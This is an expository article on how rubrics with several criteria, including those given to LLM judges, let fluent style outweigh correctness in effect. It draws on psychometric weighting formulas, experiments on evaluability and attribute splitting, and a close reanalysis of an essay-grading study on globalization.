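# How rubrics with several criteria shift graders toward what can be judged without evidence

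## What rubrics ask graders to check, and how weights on paper differ from weights in effect

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points or weights, that a grader uses to score a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and oral presentations, examination boards use them for written papers, and companies that build chatbots use them to score answers in bulk. None of this work can be marked with a simple answer key, so graders have to judge its quality. A rubric breaks that judgement into parts small enough for another grader to repeat.

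Any competent reader can judge whether a paragraph flows, but a grader needs a source, a reference answer or knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is true. Many rubrics include both kinds of criteria and add up the scores. The total can then depend mostly on the criteria that took no checking, even where the rubric gives truth the largest share of the points.

### Scores, sums and verdicts

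In holistic scoring, the grader considers all the criteria together and gives one overall score. In analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adds a more detailed type called atomic, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Even a single quality can be scored in all these ways. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) describes three ways to score the completeness of a medical answer: a general rating scale, a scale with described levels that runs from a critical omission at 1 to robust coverage at 5, and a checklist whose score is the fraction of items the answer meets.

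An analytic rubric usually combines its criteria in a weighted sum, multiplying each criterion's score by its weight and adding the results. The *nominal weight* of a criterion is the share of the points that the rubric assigns to it. A rubric can have nominal weights without stating them, because adding raw marks weights each part by its maximum mark (He, 2009, *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores*). Points can also be negative. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing chatbots, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave every criterion a value between −10 and 10. The grader decides on each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Rubrics Fail*).

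Other graders give an overall verdict, such as a grade or a choice between two answers, instead of adding up scores for each criterion. They may have a list of criteria, but often nobody has written down how much each one should count.

Much of this grading is now done by an *LLM judge*, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) prompted to score or compare texts. The prompt typically contains the question, the answer and the rubric, and the model returns a score or a verdict, sometimes with reasons. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), distinguished three set-ups: the model picks the better of two answers, scores one answer alone, or grades with a reference solution. *Autorubric* (2026) calls the LLM judge the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale, and *LLM-as-a-Judge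 in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 studies that used one on healthcare material alone. LLM judges are attractive when there is too much to grade by hand. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which assessed Google's AI-written search summaries on medical questions, had 41,180 criteria to score and used a model for all of them. Developers also use rubric scores as a signal for training new models.

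Li and colleagues describe LLM judges that receive clinical guidelines, drug references or extracts from patient records as evidence along with the answer. A judge without such evidence has only the answer, the rubric and what it learned in training.

### Grounded, text-only and keyed criteria

Suppose a patient asks two chatbots what causes type 1 diabetes. The first correctly explains that the immune system attacks the beta cells of the pancreas, which make insulin. The second, in smoother prose, wrongly explains that years of sugary food have worn out the beta cells. Both conclude that the patient will need insulin for life. A rubric for grading the replies gives half its points to correctness, a quarter to completeness and a quarter to style.

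Style, fluency, tone and organisation are *text-only criteria*, which a grader can score by reading the text alone. Correctness, if the rubric's wording is just "Is the answer factually correct?", is a *grounded criterion*, one that a grader can score reliably only by consulting evidence outside the text. The mistake in the sugary-food reply, for example, can't be detected from the text alone. Expert knowledge counts as evidence, so an endocrinologist can easily score some criteria that a lay grader can't score reliably.

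The rubric's author can do this work for the grader. Farrow and colleagues use the same diabetes question to compare the general wording with a specific one, which asks whether the answer identifies an autoimmune attack on the insulin-producing cells as the cause. This is a *keyed criterion*, meaning that it states the fact to look for. The author has already consulted the evidence, so the grader only needs to read the answer. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) treats a rubric as a store of earlier judgement and argues that without a rubric, "grading turns back into answering".

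Keyed criteria also have gaps. A reply that correctly names the autoimmune attack but then tells the patient to stop insulin once blood sugar returns to normal will pass unless the rubric includes a criterion about stopping insulin. Loose wording creates another gap. A *presence criterion* is one that a text meets by containing something, such as a named fact, a disclaimer or a heading. "Mentions the beta cells" is a presence criterion, and both the true reply and the false one about sugary food meet it.

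Completeness is harder to classify. *Does the Citation Matter?* defines it by what physicians expect in a response to a patient: the key steps, the caveats, and the symptoms that should raise an alarm. A lay grader can see that a reply is long and has paragraphs on causes, treatment and outlook, but will probably not notice that it omits the warning signs of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Accuracy can also be judged partly from the text, because the paper's definition includes hedging where the evidence is uncertain. A lay grader can see whether a reply hedges, but it takes a doctor to know whether the evidence calls for it. So a grader may apply a criterion as text-only even though its author meant it to be grounded.

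Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by whether their criteria rest on the task, the model's behaviour or outside knowledge. The grounded, text-only and keyed categories instead depend on what the grader still has to look up. The autoimmune criterion, for example, comes from outside knowledge but leaves the grader nothing to look up.

### Nominal and effective weight

Psychometricians have long distinguished the weight a designer intends for a part of a test from the weight that part turns out to have. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, treats nominal weights as expressing the user's intent. A part's *effective weight* is the proportion of the variance in total scores that it accounts for, where variance is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. If every text gets the same score on a criterion, that criterion has no variance and cannot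 affect how the texts rank, however many points it is worth.

Write s_j for the score on criterion j, w_j for its nominal weight, and S for the weighted total, so that S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … over all the criteria. Then:

effective weight of criterion j = w_j Cov(s_j, S) / Var(S)

Cov, the covariance, measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1, because the covariance of the total with itself is its variance. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace the measure to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, and warn that a share can come out negative, which happens when a criterion runs strongly enough against the rest. (Concision might do so in a rubric that otherwise rewards coverage.)

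The covariance in the formula is the sum of w_j Var(s_j), which comes from the criterion's own spread, and the total of w_k Cov(s_j, s_k) over all other criteria k. So apart from its nominal weight, a criterion gains influence when its scores spread widely and when they move together with scores on other criteria. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, describe the second effect as a set of implicit weights that nobody chose.

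*What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014) shows that the unique contribution of a part is unambiguously defined only when the scores do not correlate. In this simplest case, a criterion's contribution is the square of its weight times its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), divided by the sum of these squares for all criteria. Suppose a grader with no medical knowledge scores a large batch of replies about diabetes on a five-point scale. The grader cannot check correctness, so nearly every reply gets about a 3 for it.

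| Criterion | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Weight × deviation | Squared | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 9% |
| Completeness | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 36% |
| Style | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 56% |

The squares add up to 0.1125, and the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Correctness carries half the points but has about a tenth of the influence of all the other criteria combined.

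This can change how the two replies from earlier are ranked. Suppose the grader gives the true reply 3.1 for correctness, 3.5 for completeness and 3.0 for style, and the smoother false one 2.9, 3.5 and 4.5. The weighted totals are 3.175 and 3.45, so the false reply wins even though the grader scored the true one higher for correctness. An endocrinologist who gave them 5 and 1 for correctness, and left the other scores alone, would have produced totals of 4.125 and 2.5.

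Squaring makes the contrast look larger than other conventions do. The University of Illinois' *Weighting & Combining Grading Components*, a guide for instructors, compares standard deviations directly. When one exam has twice the spread of another and the instructor adds the scores, the guide puts their weights at 66 and 33 percent. The covariance formula gives the same result if the two exams correlate perfectly, but 80 and 20 percent if they do not correlate at all. By the guide's method, the diabetes shares would be 18 percent for correctness, 36 for completeness and 45 for style, a smaller contrast in the same order. Squaring also raises the benchmark for correctness. With equal spreads on all three criteria and no correlation, correctness would have had 67 percent of the variance, so its fall to 9 percent is larger than a comparison with its 50 percent of the points suggests.

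Yes-or-no criteria behave the same way. The standard deviation of such a criterion is 0.5 if half the answers meet it, but only about 0.2 if 96 in 100 do. If a judge ticks "contains no factual errors" for almost every answer, that criterion does little to separate the answers' scores.

Criteria with equal weights can still affect the total score unequally if some of them are correlated. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administrative work equally, and standardises all three so that their spreads match. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and publications correlate with neither, publications account for 23 percent of the variance in the total score and the other two for 39 percent each.

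The same mechanism can make a flawed rubric appear to work. *Halo* is the spillover of a general impression, or of one criterion's score, into the scores on other criteria. Suppose the grader who cannot check the facts stops giving every reply a 3 for correctness and instead gives well-written replies higher marks and badly written ones lower marks. Suppose also that the weights and the other spreads stay as before, and that the true accuracy of the replies is unrelated to their style or completeness.

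| How the grader scores correctness | Standard deviation of correctness | Correctness | Completeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same score for every reply | 0.2 | 9% | 36% | 56% |
| Follows style, within a narrow range | 0.2 | 22% | 25% | 54% |
| Follows style, over a wider range | 0.64 | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Checks the facts | 0.64 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

In the last two rows, correctness has exactly its nominal weight. (A criterion accounts for half the variance whenever its weighted spread equals that of the rest of the sum, whatever the correlation between them.) Yet the total correlates with the truth at about 0.7 when the grader checks the facts, and at zero when the grader follows style. An effective weight measures how much a column of scores moves the total, not whether those scores reflect the criterion named in the column's heading. Checking that requires some independent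 knowledge of which replies were right.

This also limits what arithmetic can fix. The Illinois guide recommends converting marks to standard scores before weighting them, and Beauducel and Kock give a matrix formula that makes the contributions match the intended weights even when the parts correlate. Either method would restore the influence of the correctness column in the first row. So would a larger nominal weight, though correctness would need about 76 of every 100 points to account for half the variance. But if the small differences between 2.9 and 3.1 were guesses, all three methods would give those guesses more influence on the total.

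### Four routes toward text-only criteria

Before grading begins, a rubric's composition can already favor criteria that graders can judge from the text alone. Its author may give correctness ten points in a hundred, leave it out, or write five lines about presentation for each line about fact. Even a perfect grader's totals would then mostly reflect presentation. A reader can often detect this imbalance by counting the points.

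*Compression* occurs when a grader gives nearly the same score to every text on a criterion, usually because the grader has no way to check it. In the formula, the criterion's own variance shrinks. This low variance is easy to misread, because a careful expert will also produce it if all the replies in a batch are correct. In that case, correctness should do little to separate the replies. The only way to distinguish the careful expert from a grader who gave up is to use a batch whose accuracy someone has established separately.

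Halo changes the effective weights through the covariances between scores. A correlation between correctness and style scores is weak evidence of halo, because people who know a subject may also tend to write about it well. Better evidence comes from texts altered to separate the two qualities, for instance by adding errors to a fluent answer while leaving the rest of its wording unchanged. If the style score then falls, or the correctness score stays high because the prose is good, halo is the more likely explanation.

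When a grader gives an overall verdict, no explicit formula combines the criteria. The grader weighs them privately and may give some more weight than the rubric or its author intended, which is called *implicit reweighting*. A researcher can estimate it by also collecting scores on each criterion and fitting the weights that best predict the verdicts from those scores. The estimates are less reliable when the criteria correlate strongly, because if the fluent answers that win are mostly accurate too, the effects of fluency and accuracy are hard to separate. Any halo effect in the separate scores also distorts the estimates.

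The routes can operate together, and halo can hide compression, as the table of shares illustrates. They also need different fixes. Changing the point values can correct a lopsided composition, but a grader who cannot check facts needs evidence or keyed criteria.

Whether a shift toward text-only criteria is an error depends on what the score is for. An examiner testing whether candidates can organise an argument in a foreign language has good reason to overlook a wrong date for a battle, so a low effective weight for historical accuracy does no harm. The same pattern of scores would be dangerous for a patient deciding what to do about insulin. The nominal weights are some evidence of the purpose, but they aren't conclusive, because rubric writers sometimes copy their points from an older rubric or divide them evenly for convenience.

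## Experiments on weighting: attributes that are hard to evaluate and attributes split into parts

Dividing a rubric's points evenly for convenience is still a decision about weights. Psychologists studied how such decisions go wrong long before anyone used rubrics to grade chatbots. Their subjects priced second-hand goods, set priorities among objectives and predicted students' grades. None of them graded with a rubric, so the findings apply to rubrics only by analogy.

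### Attributes that people cannot judge in isolation

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered clearly more for the larger one. Students who saw only one offered more for the smaller one, about $24 compared with $20 for the larger. The gap between those two offers was weak on its own (p = .1), but the reversal between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was highly significant.

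*Evaluability* is how easily a person can tell how good a value is without comparing it to anything. A torn cover on a music dictionary is easy to evaluate, but 10,000 entries is hard because few people know whether that is a lot. Hsee hypothesized that when people judge options one at a time, attributes that are hard to evaluate lose influence and easier ones gain it. Comparing options side by side restores the influence of the harder attributes, because people can see that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000.

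In a second experiment, 112 students set salaries for programmers who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered a mean of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*). Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 to the experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. To measure evaluability, Hsee also asked students who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of each attribute. On a scale from 1 to 4, grades averaged 3.7 and programming experience 2.1.

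The best evidence for the hypothesis is that Hsee could eliminate the reversal. The test used two CD players that differed in capacity and in total harmonic distortion, a measure of sound quality. All 202 students were told that lower distortion means better sound. Some were also told that most players on the market have distortion between .002 and .012 percent.

| What students knew and saw | .003% distortion, holds 5 CDs | .01% distortion, holds 20 CDs |
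|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |

Even when students saw a single player, sound quality decided the price once they had read one sentence about the range. This also counts against the rival explanation that people give their most important attribute more weight when they compare options, because knowing the range doesn't make sound quality any more important.

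An experiment with televisions worked in the opposite direction. Hsee gave 98 students two ratings for each set, one for picture clarity and one for the warranty, without explaining the units. The set with the clearer picture came out ahead whether students saw both sets or only one, though not significantly when they saw one. When Hsee explained that the warranty rating was its length in months, students who saw one set tended to offer more for the set with the longer warranty (p = .12, though the reversal as a whole was significant). Clarity had lost influence although nothing about it had changed. A rubric might similarly reduce the influence of correctness by describing good organisation in detail and leaving "accurate" undefined.

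Ratings of an attribute can vary little when people don't know its scale, an effect that closely resembles compression. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential from 0 to 10, given a score on a fictional exam. When students knew nothing about the exam's scale, average ratings ran only from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for a score of 1,400. When they knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages ran from 3.04 to 8.30. The variance among the four averages was about 53 times larger when students knew the scale.

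Still, these are averages over groups. Hsee and colleagues expect that judgements of an unfamiliar value will be neutral on average, but that individual judgements may vary a lot. A grader who guesses 2 for one reply and 5 for the next is adding noise to the total, not compressing the scores.

Studies have found reversals of this kind in many settings. In a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, which Hsee and colleagues review, people judged ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements directly, 75 percent found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When people rated the settlements one at a time, 71 percent rated the equal split higher. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw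 the sets separately. Hsee allows that other mechanisms can also produce such reversals. In the neighbour study, for instance, people might have used different rules to combine attributes when comparing options than when rating one alone.

The bigger difficulty for grading is that "hard to evaluate" and "needs outside evidence" are different problems. The students knew exactly how many entries each dictionary had, but not whether that was a lot. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows that a foreign hotel charges $50 but can't tell whether that is a good price. A lay grader of the diabetes replies, by contrast, doesn't know the value itself, such as how many errors a reply contains. Comparing the replies side by side shows that they disagree about why the beta cells fail, but not which one is right. Knowing that most replies contain zero to four errors wouldn't help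 either, because the grader can't spot an error.

Grounded criteria probably also lose influence, but comparing replies probably won't restore much of it. Comparison should help more with completeness, because if one reply warns about ketoacidosis, a lay grader can at least see that the other doesn't.

### Attributes split into parts

*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) examines value trees, which are diagrams that break broad objectives down into narrower attributes. Each tree had three objectives, and the number of attributes specifying them varied from three to six. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree that had more detail, even though splitting an objective shouldn't change its total weight. This *splitting effect* appeared with several ways of eliciting weights, though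 somewhat less with methods that derive the weights from overall judgements. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out attributes makes them more salient and easier to bring to mind.

Later studies mostly found the same effect. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, identified five experiments that focused on splitting, and splitting changed the weights in all five. The effect has appeared even among people told to avoid it. Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real decisions about energy and the environment, where the structure of the objectives hierarchy again seemed to influence the weights substantially. These decisions are harder to interpret than the experiments, since a team may list more detail under an objective because it cares more about it.

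In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) raised a serious objection to the early experiments' practice of averaging weights over large groups. Averages tend toward even weights whatever weights the individuals choose. If one person divides the weight 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80, the average is an even split that neither chose. A branch's average share will therefore tend to rise as more attributes are added to it.

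Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, therefore looked at individuals' weights and found that they changed with the structure of the tree. The direction of the change was less regular than the averages had suggested. According to *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, which covers the same experiment, dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight.

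That work attributes the effect to people's tendency to give numbers that mostly express a ranking, combined with the requirement that weights sum to one. Suppose a rubric's author gives correctness 10 points and presentation 5, so that correctness has 67 percent of the weight, and then replaces presentation with organisation, fluency and tone. A consistent author would divide the 5 points among the three new criteria, but one thinking mainly in ranks might give them 5, 4 and 3, which would reduce correctness to 45 percent.

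*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes a slightly different process, in which people start from equal weights and adjust too little. A rubric author who believes correctness deserves half the weight, but moves only halfway there from an equal share, would give it 35 percent with five criteria and 30 percent with ten.

Many rubrics give every item one point, with no adjustment for splitting. In those rubrics, splitting an attribute changes the weights through arithmetic alone. One correctness item among five equally weighted items carries 20 percent of the points. If the rubric's author expands the other four items into nine, correctness carries 10 percent, even though nobody decided that it matters less. The correctness item would have to be worth 2.25 points to keep its 20 percent.

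The effective weight can fall further than that, because items split from one quality tend to rise and fall together. Suppose all the items have the same spread, correctness is uncorrelated with the other items, and those correlate with one another at 0.5. The effective weight of correctness is then 1/11, or about 9 percent, in the five-item rubric and 1/46, or about 2 percent, in the ten-item one. Doubling the number of items halves the nominal weight of correctness and cuts its effective weight to about a quarter of what it was.

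This arithmetic favours whatever the author lists in detail, whether or not it can be judged from the text alone. An endocrinologist who replaces "is the answer correct?" with six keyed criteria, and keeps the other four items, raises the share of factual items from 20 to 60 percent. An author who doesn't know the subject can't write those six items, but can easily write six about headings, tone and paragraph length. That seems the most likely way for splitting to push a rubric toward what graders can judge without evidence.

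A partial remedy is to decide how much weight each broad quality gets before listing its items. Marttunen and colleagues describe projects that hid the sub-objectives until participants had weighted the main objectives. The drawback is that people avoid giving main objectives very high or very low weights, so when a main objective has few sub-objectives, each can end up with too much weight. Warning people about the biases seems unreliable on its own, although Pöyhönen reports one experiment in which greater awareness of the method reduced them.

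It is less clear how much each extra split matters when people judge the weights themselves. The nearest figures come from a related effect in gambling. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, found that when one event was displayed as two, people chose the option it favoured more often, by about 19.5 percentage points, and that further splits added less. People who write rubrics might show the same pattern, but choosing between gambles is very different from allocating marks.

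### Irrelevant details and the dilution effect

Splitting an attribute adds items that are at least relevant to the verdict. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) studied the *dilution effect*, in which worthless extra information makes people's predictions more moderate. According to *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989), people in their work made strong predictions about a student's grade average when they knew only that the student studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions were more moderate when they also learned things such as how many plants the student kept.

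Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with students at Berkeley, using details that at least 80 percent of a separate group had rated as having no predictive value. When participants knew only how many hours a student studied, their predictions averaged 0.575 grade points from the typical grade of 3.0. Adding the irrelevant details reduced that distance to 0.315. Among participants who expected to explain their reasoning in a taped interview, the details reduced it from 0.62 to 0.11. Expecting an interview seems to have made them work harder to find meaning in the details. One participant decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable and would therefore probably do poorly.

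Nisbett and colleagues thought that people judge how closely a person resembles an outcome. The idle student resembles someone with poor grades, and each unrelated detail weakens the resemblance. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, accept that fit matters but deny that irrelevance weakens it. They argue that the original details happened to be untypical of the category, and that more typical ones can remove or reverse the effect. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to a norm of conversation, by which people assume that anything an experimenter tells them is relevant to the question.

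The basic finding behind these explanations is also uncertain. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, ran a preregistered version of the grade task with 796 participants and found no dilution. Each of Tetlock and Boettger's averages comes from about 20 people, so the newer result is more trustworthy for grade predictions. It doesn't establish whether dilution occurs in other tasks. Eilifsen et al. (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, found that dilution in auditors' judgements of fraud risk was smaller when the auditors answered with frequencies instead of probabilities.

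Even if dilution is real, it describes rubric grading poorly. Dilution comes from irrelevant information, but style is relevant when the rubric gives points for it, and a grader who assumes that every listed criterion matters is reading the rubric correctly. Dilution also makes both high and low judgements more moderate, whereas the worry is that fluent prose raises scores. At most, the experiments give some reason to suspect that a serious error will count for less in an overall verdict when the grader has many other things to consider.

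A similar problem arises from the arithmetic when a rubric adds up points. If a rubric has five equally weighted items and a reply meets all of them except correctness, the reply scores 80 percent. With five more items of the same weight that every reply meets, such as "responds in English", it scores 90 percent. The ranking of the replies doesn't change, but if the pass mark is 85 percent, the incorrect reply now passes.

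## A five-part essay rubric tested on a fluent wrong essay and an error-filled right one

Experiments on essay marking offer more direct evidence, because the participants graded written work, some of them with a rubric. Without a rubric, readers disagree widely about what makes an essay good. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers, who included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, were given no common standard. On a nine-grade scale, 94 percent of the papers received at least seven different grades, and the median correlation between pairs of readers was only .31.

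More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to one reader. The systematic disagreement was between five "schools of thought", groups of readers whose grades tended to rise and fall together. Readers in each school implicitly gave similar weights to the qualities of an essay. A rubric with fixed points for each quality should make all readers use the same weights, but only if they can judge one quality without being swayed by another.

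### Telling raters to ignore the errors

Rafoth and Rubin (1984) tested this by varying the content of essays separately from their mechanics (spelling, punctuation and grammar). Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, a dissertation that Rubin supervised, reports that mechanical errors significantly influenced judgements of quality even among raters explicitly told to disregard them. Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) recount in *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* that Scannell and Marshall (1966) asked readers to grade a history essay on content alone, and versions with more than three spelling errors per hundred words still got lower marks.

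Other researchers, such as Freedman (1979), found that content and organisation mattered more to raters than errors did. Gardiner thinks that studies are hard to compare because they define content differently. Several used length, while Rafoth and Rubin used the density of propositions, roughly how many separate claims a passage makes for its length. Neither measure depends on whether the claims are true. A reader can tell that a paragraph makes few claims without looking anything up, so Rafoth and Rubin's experiment compared two qualities that can both be judged from the text alone.

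### Two essays about globalization

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, compared a polished essay with one that fully answered an exam question. The question asked for a brief history of globalization, its economic, social and political impact, how information technology had affected its speed, and an account of outsourcing and offshoring.

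They adapted the "wrong" essay from a text by professional writers at the Social Science Research Council. It is fluent and well punctuated, but it cites no sources, includes almost no history and never mentions outsourcing. They compiled the "right" essay from online material. It covers the four parts in order, lists eight sources and contains 20 planted errors, two of which ("egzisted" and "iconomy") are in the first sentence.

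"Wrong" here means that the essay doesn't answer the question, not that its facts are false. Anyone with the exam question could see this by reading the essay. The study is therefore a poor test of what happens when graders can't check a criterion, but a better test of whether they use a rubric properly when they can.

The rubric had five items, each with four described levels:

- structural organisation and clarity (25 points)
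- understanding and synthesis of the material, as shown in the argument (25)
- understanding the goals and implications of globalization (25)
- support and citation of sources (15)
- mechanics (10)

The globalization item lists the topics the exam question asked for, so raters can grade it almost as if they had an answer key. The argument item is much looser. Its top level describes understanding "displayed by clear, concrete language and complex ideas", and every level mentions the writer's confidence with the material. A rater who gave fluent prose high marks for understanding was, to some extent, following the rubric.

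Each student marked one of the two essays. Among the education students, most of them new teachers, 71 marked the wrong essay and 108 the right one. Among the business and marketing students, 85 marked the wrong essay and 72 the right one. Everyone first gave the essay a mark out of 100 without the rubric, then marked it again with the rubric.

### Where the wrong essay gained its lead

With the rubric, the wrong essay averaged 68.2 points and the right one 58.8. Rezaei and Lovorn published the average for each item, which shows where the gap of about 9.4 points came from.

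| Item | Wrong essay | Right essay | Wrong minus right | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation (25) | 16.55 | 13.52 | 3.03 | 32% |
| Understanding: argument (25) | 17.86 | 15.43 | 2.43 | 26% |
| Understanding: globalization (25) | 18.15 | 16.05 | 2.10 | 22% |
| Support and citation (15) | 8.65 | 9.29 | −0.64 | −7% |
| Mechanics (10) | 7.00 | 4.47 | 2.53 | 27% |
| Total (100) | 68.21 | 58.77 | 9.44 | 100% |

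With only two texts, an item's effective weight is its share of the score gap, so the last column gives the effective weights for these two averages. Mechanics had 10 percent of the points but accounted for 27 percent of the gap. That part of the gap is legitimate, because the right essay was full of mechanical errors and the rubric gave points for avoiding them.

The two understanding items are more troubling. Together they had half the points and 48 percent of the effect, so their effective weight was about right, but the scores were wrong because their 4.5 points favoured the essay that didn't answer the question. The imagined grader who let style decide the correctness marks for the diabetes replies had the same problem.

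Even if raters had given both essays the same marks for understanding, the wrong one would still have scored 4.9 points higher overall, so the right essay needed a lead of about 5 out of the 50 points for understanding. That seems a small lead to expect for an essay that covers all four parts of the question over one that leaves out outsourcing.

Some raters seem to have penalised the errors on purpose. When Rezaei and Lovorn asked them to justify their grades, several replied that a student who hadn't taken the time to check the spelling deserved a poor grade. These raters could explain why the errors affected their grading, whereas a halo effect is usually thought to go unnoticed by the grader. They were punishing carelessness, and may have thought ten points for mechanics too small a penalty.

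Still, some of the gap may be fair. The right essay seems to have problems beyond spelling and grammar, though Rezaei and Lovorn write that it had no others. It describes political globalization as the creation of a world government, its section on information technology drifts into a list of pop-culture fads and sporting events, and much of it consists of sentence fragments. A careful rater could mark it down for organisation, and perhaps a little for understanding, without being swayed by the spelling. The wrong essay does discuss trade, culture and information technology, so 18 out of 25 for "general knowledge" of the topic is generous but not absurd.

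#### Points for citations that did not exist

The citation scores are harder to explain. Raters gave the wrong essay an average of 8.65 points out of 15 for support and citation, although it had no citations or references. The rubric lists having no references under 0 to 3 points and "mostly accurate source citation" under 8 to 11. The right essay, which listed eight sources, averaged only 0.64 points more than the wrong one.

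Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that the wrong essay's impressive style heavily influenced the raters. That is plausible, though the item also covers supporting ideas, and the wrong essay has some of those. The exam question also didn't ask for citations, so some raters may have thought it unfair to deduct many points for leaving them out. If every rater had given the wrong essay 3 points on this item, the most that the lowest level allows, its lead would have shrunk from 9.4 points to 3.8.

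Some citation scores exceed the item's maximum of 15. The highest was 22 for the wrong essay and 19 for the right one. Either some raters didn't look at the maximum or somebody entered the data incorrectly.

#### Raters who are missing from the description

The participant counts also cast doubt on the size of the gap. The paper gives a total of 326 participants, but the four groups add up to 336, and the item averages come from 467 sets of scores. The 180 sets for the right essay match the size of the two groups that marked it. The wrong essay has 287 sets, 131 more than its two groups could have produced, and the paper doesn't identify the extra raters.

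For the published averages to fit together, the extra raters must have given the wrong essay about 74.7 points, compared with 62.8 from the two groups that the paper describes. Without the extra raters, the gap falls from 9.4 points to about 4.0. The paper doesn't report item scores by group, so nobody can redo the item-by-item breakdown for the described groups alone. The table above is therefore better evidence about which items favoured the wrong essay than about how many points each contributed.

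### The same essays with and without the rubric

The obvious defence of the rubric is that raters would have done worse without it. The group averages suggest otherwise.

| Raters | Marking | Right essay | Wrong essay | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Without rubric | 72.8 | 79.6 | −6.8 |
| Education students | With rubric | 58.5 | 68.0 | −9.5 |
| Business students | Without rubric | 73.1 | 67.8 | +5.3 |
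| Business students | With rubric | 59.2 | 58.4 | +0.8 |

In both groups, the right essay's marks fell relative to the wrong one's when raters used the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn tested whether marks fell with the rubric, and found that they did for all four groups, but they didn't test this relative shift. Their published t-values allow a rough check. The shift for the education students is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so it could easily be chance. The shift for the business students is 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, and is probably not chance.

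A wider spread of marks could also explain the education result. Contrary to Rezaei and Lovorn's prediction, raters spread their marks more widely with the rubric. In the education groups, the standard deviation rose from about 10 points to 15, which would widen any existing gap in points. The right essay was 0.66 standard deviations behind without the rubric and 0.63 behind with it, so the relative gap barely changed. Among the business students, the right essay's lead fell from 0.46 standard deviations to 0.06, which a wider spread can't explain.

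So the evidence that the rubric itself did harm comes mostly from the business students. Their ratings don't fit well with the claim that mechanics sway raters, since they preferred the right essay before using the rubric and rated the two about equally with it. The researchers had chosen these students for their relative knowledge of the topic, according to their follow-up paper. Perhaps knowing something about outsourcing helped them notice that one essay had left it out. They then had to score organisation and mechanics separately under the rubric, and the right essay was weaker on both. This is only a guess, because the groups differed in other ways too, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to them at random.

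Another problem is that everyone marked without the rubric first, so the second mark also reflects a second look at the essay, which may simply turn up more faults. The first mark could also have anchored the second, since a rater who has just given an essay 80 has some reason to find points for it, even on the citation item. Singer and LeMahieu, in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, recommend giving the overall score before the analytic scores when readers have to give both. That may be good practice in an examination, but an experiment on the effect of a rubric needs some raters who use the rubric first.

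### What a two-hour workshop changed

Hardly any of these raters had received training in this rubric. Large testing programmes, by contrast, train, certify and monitor their raters, who learn to apply the rubric from sample answers (Palermo, 2022).

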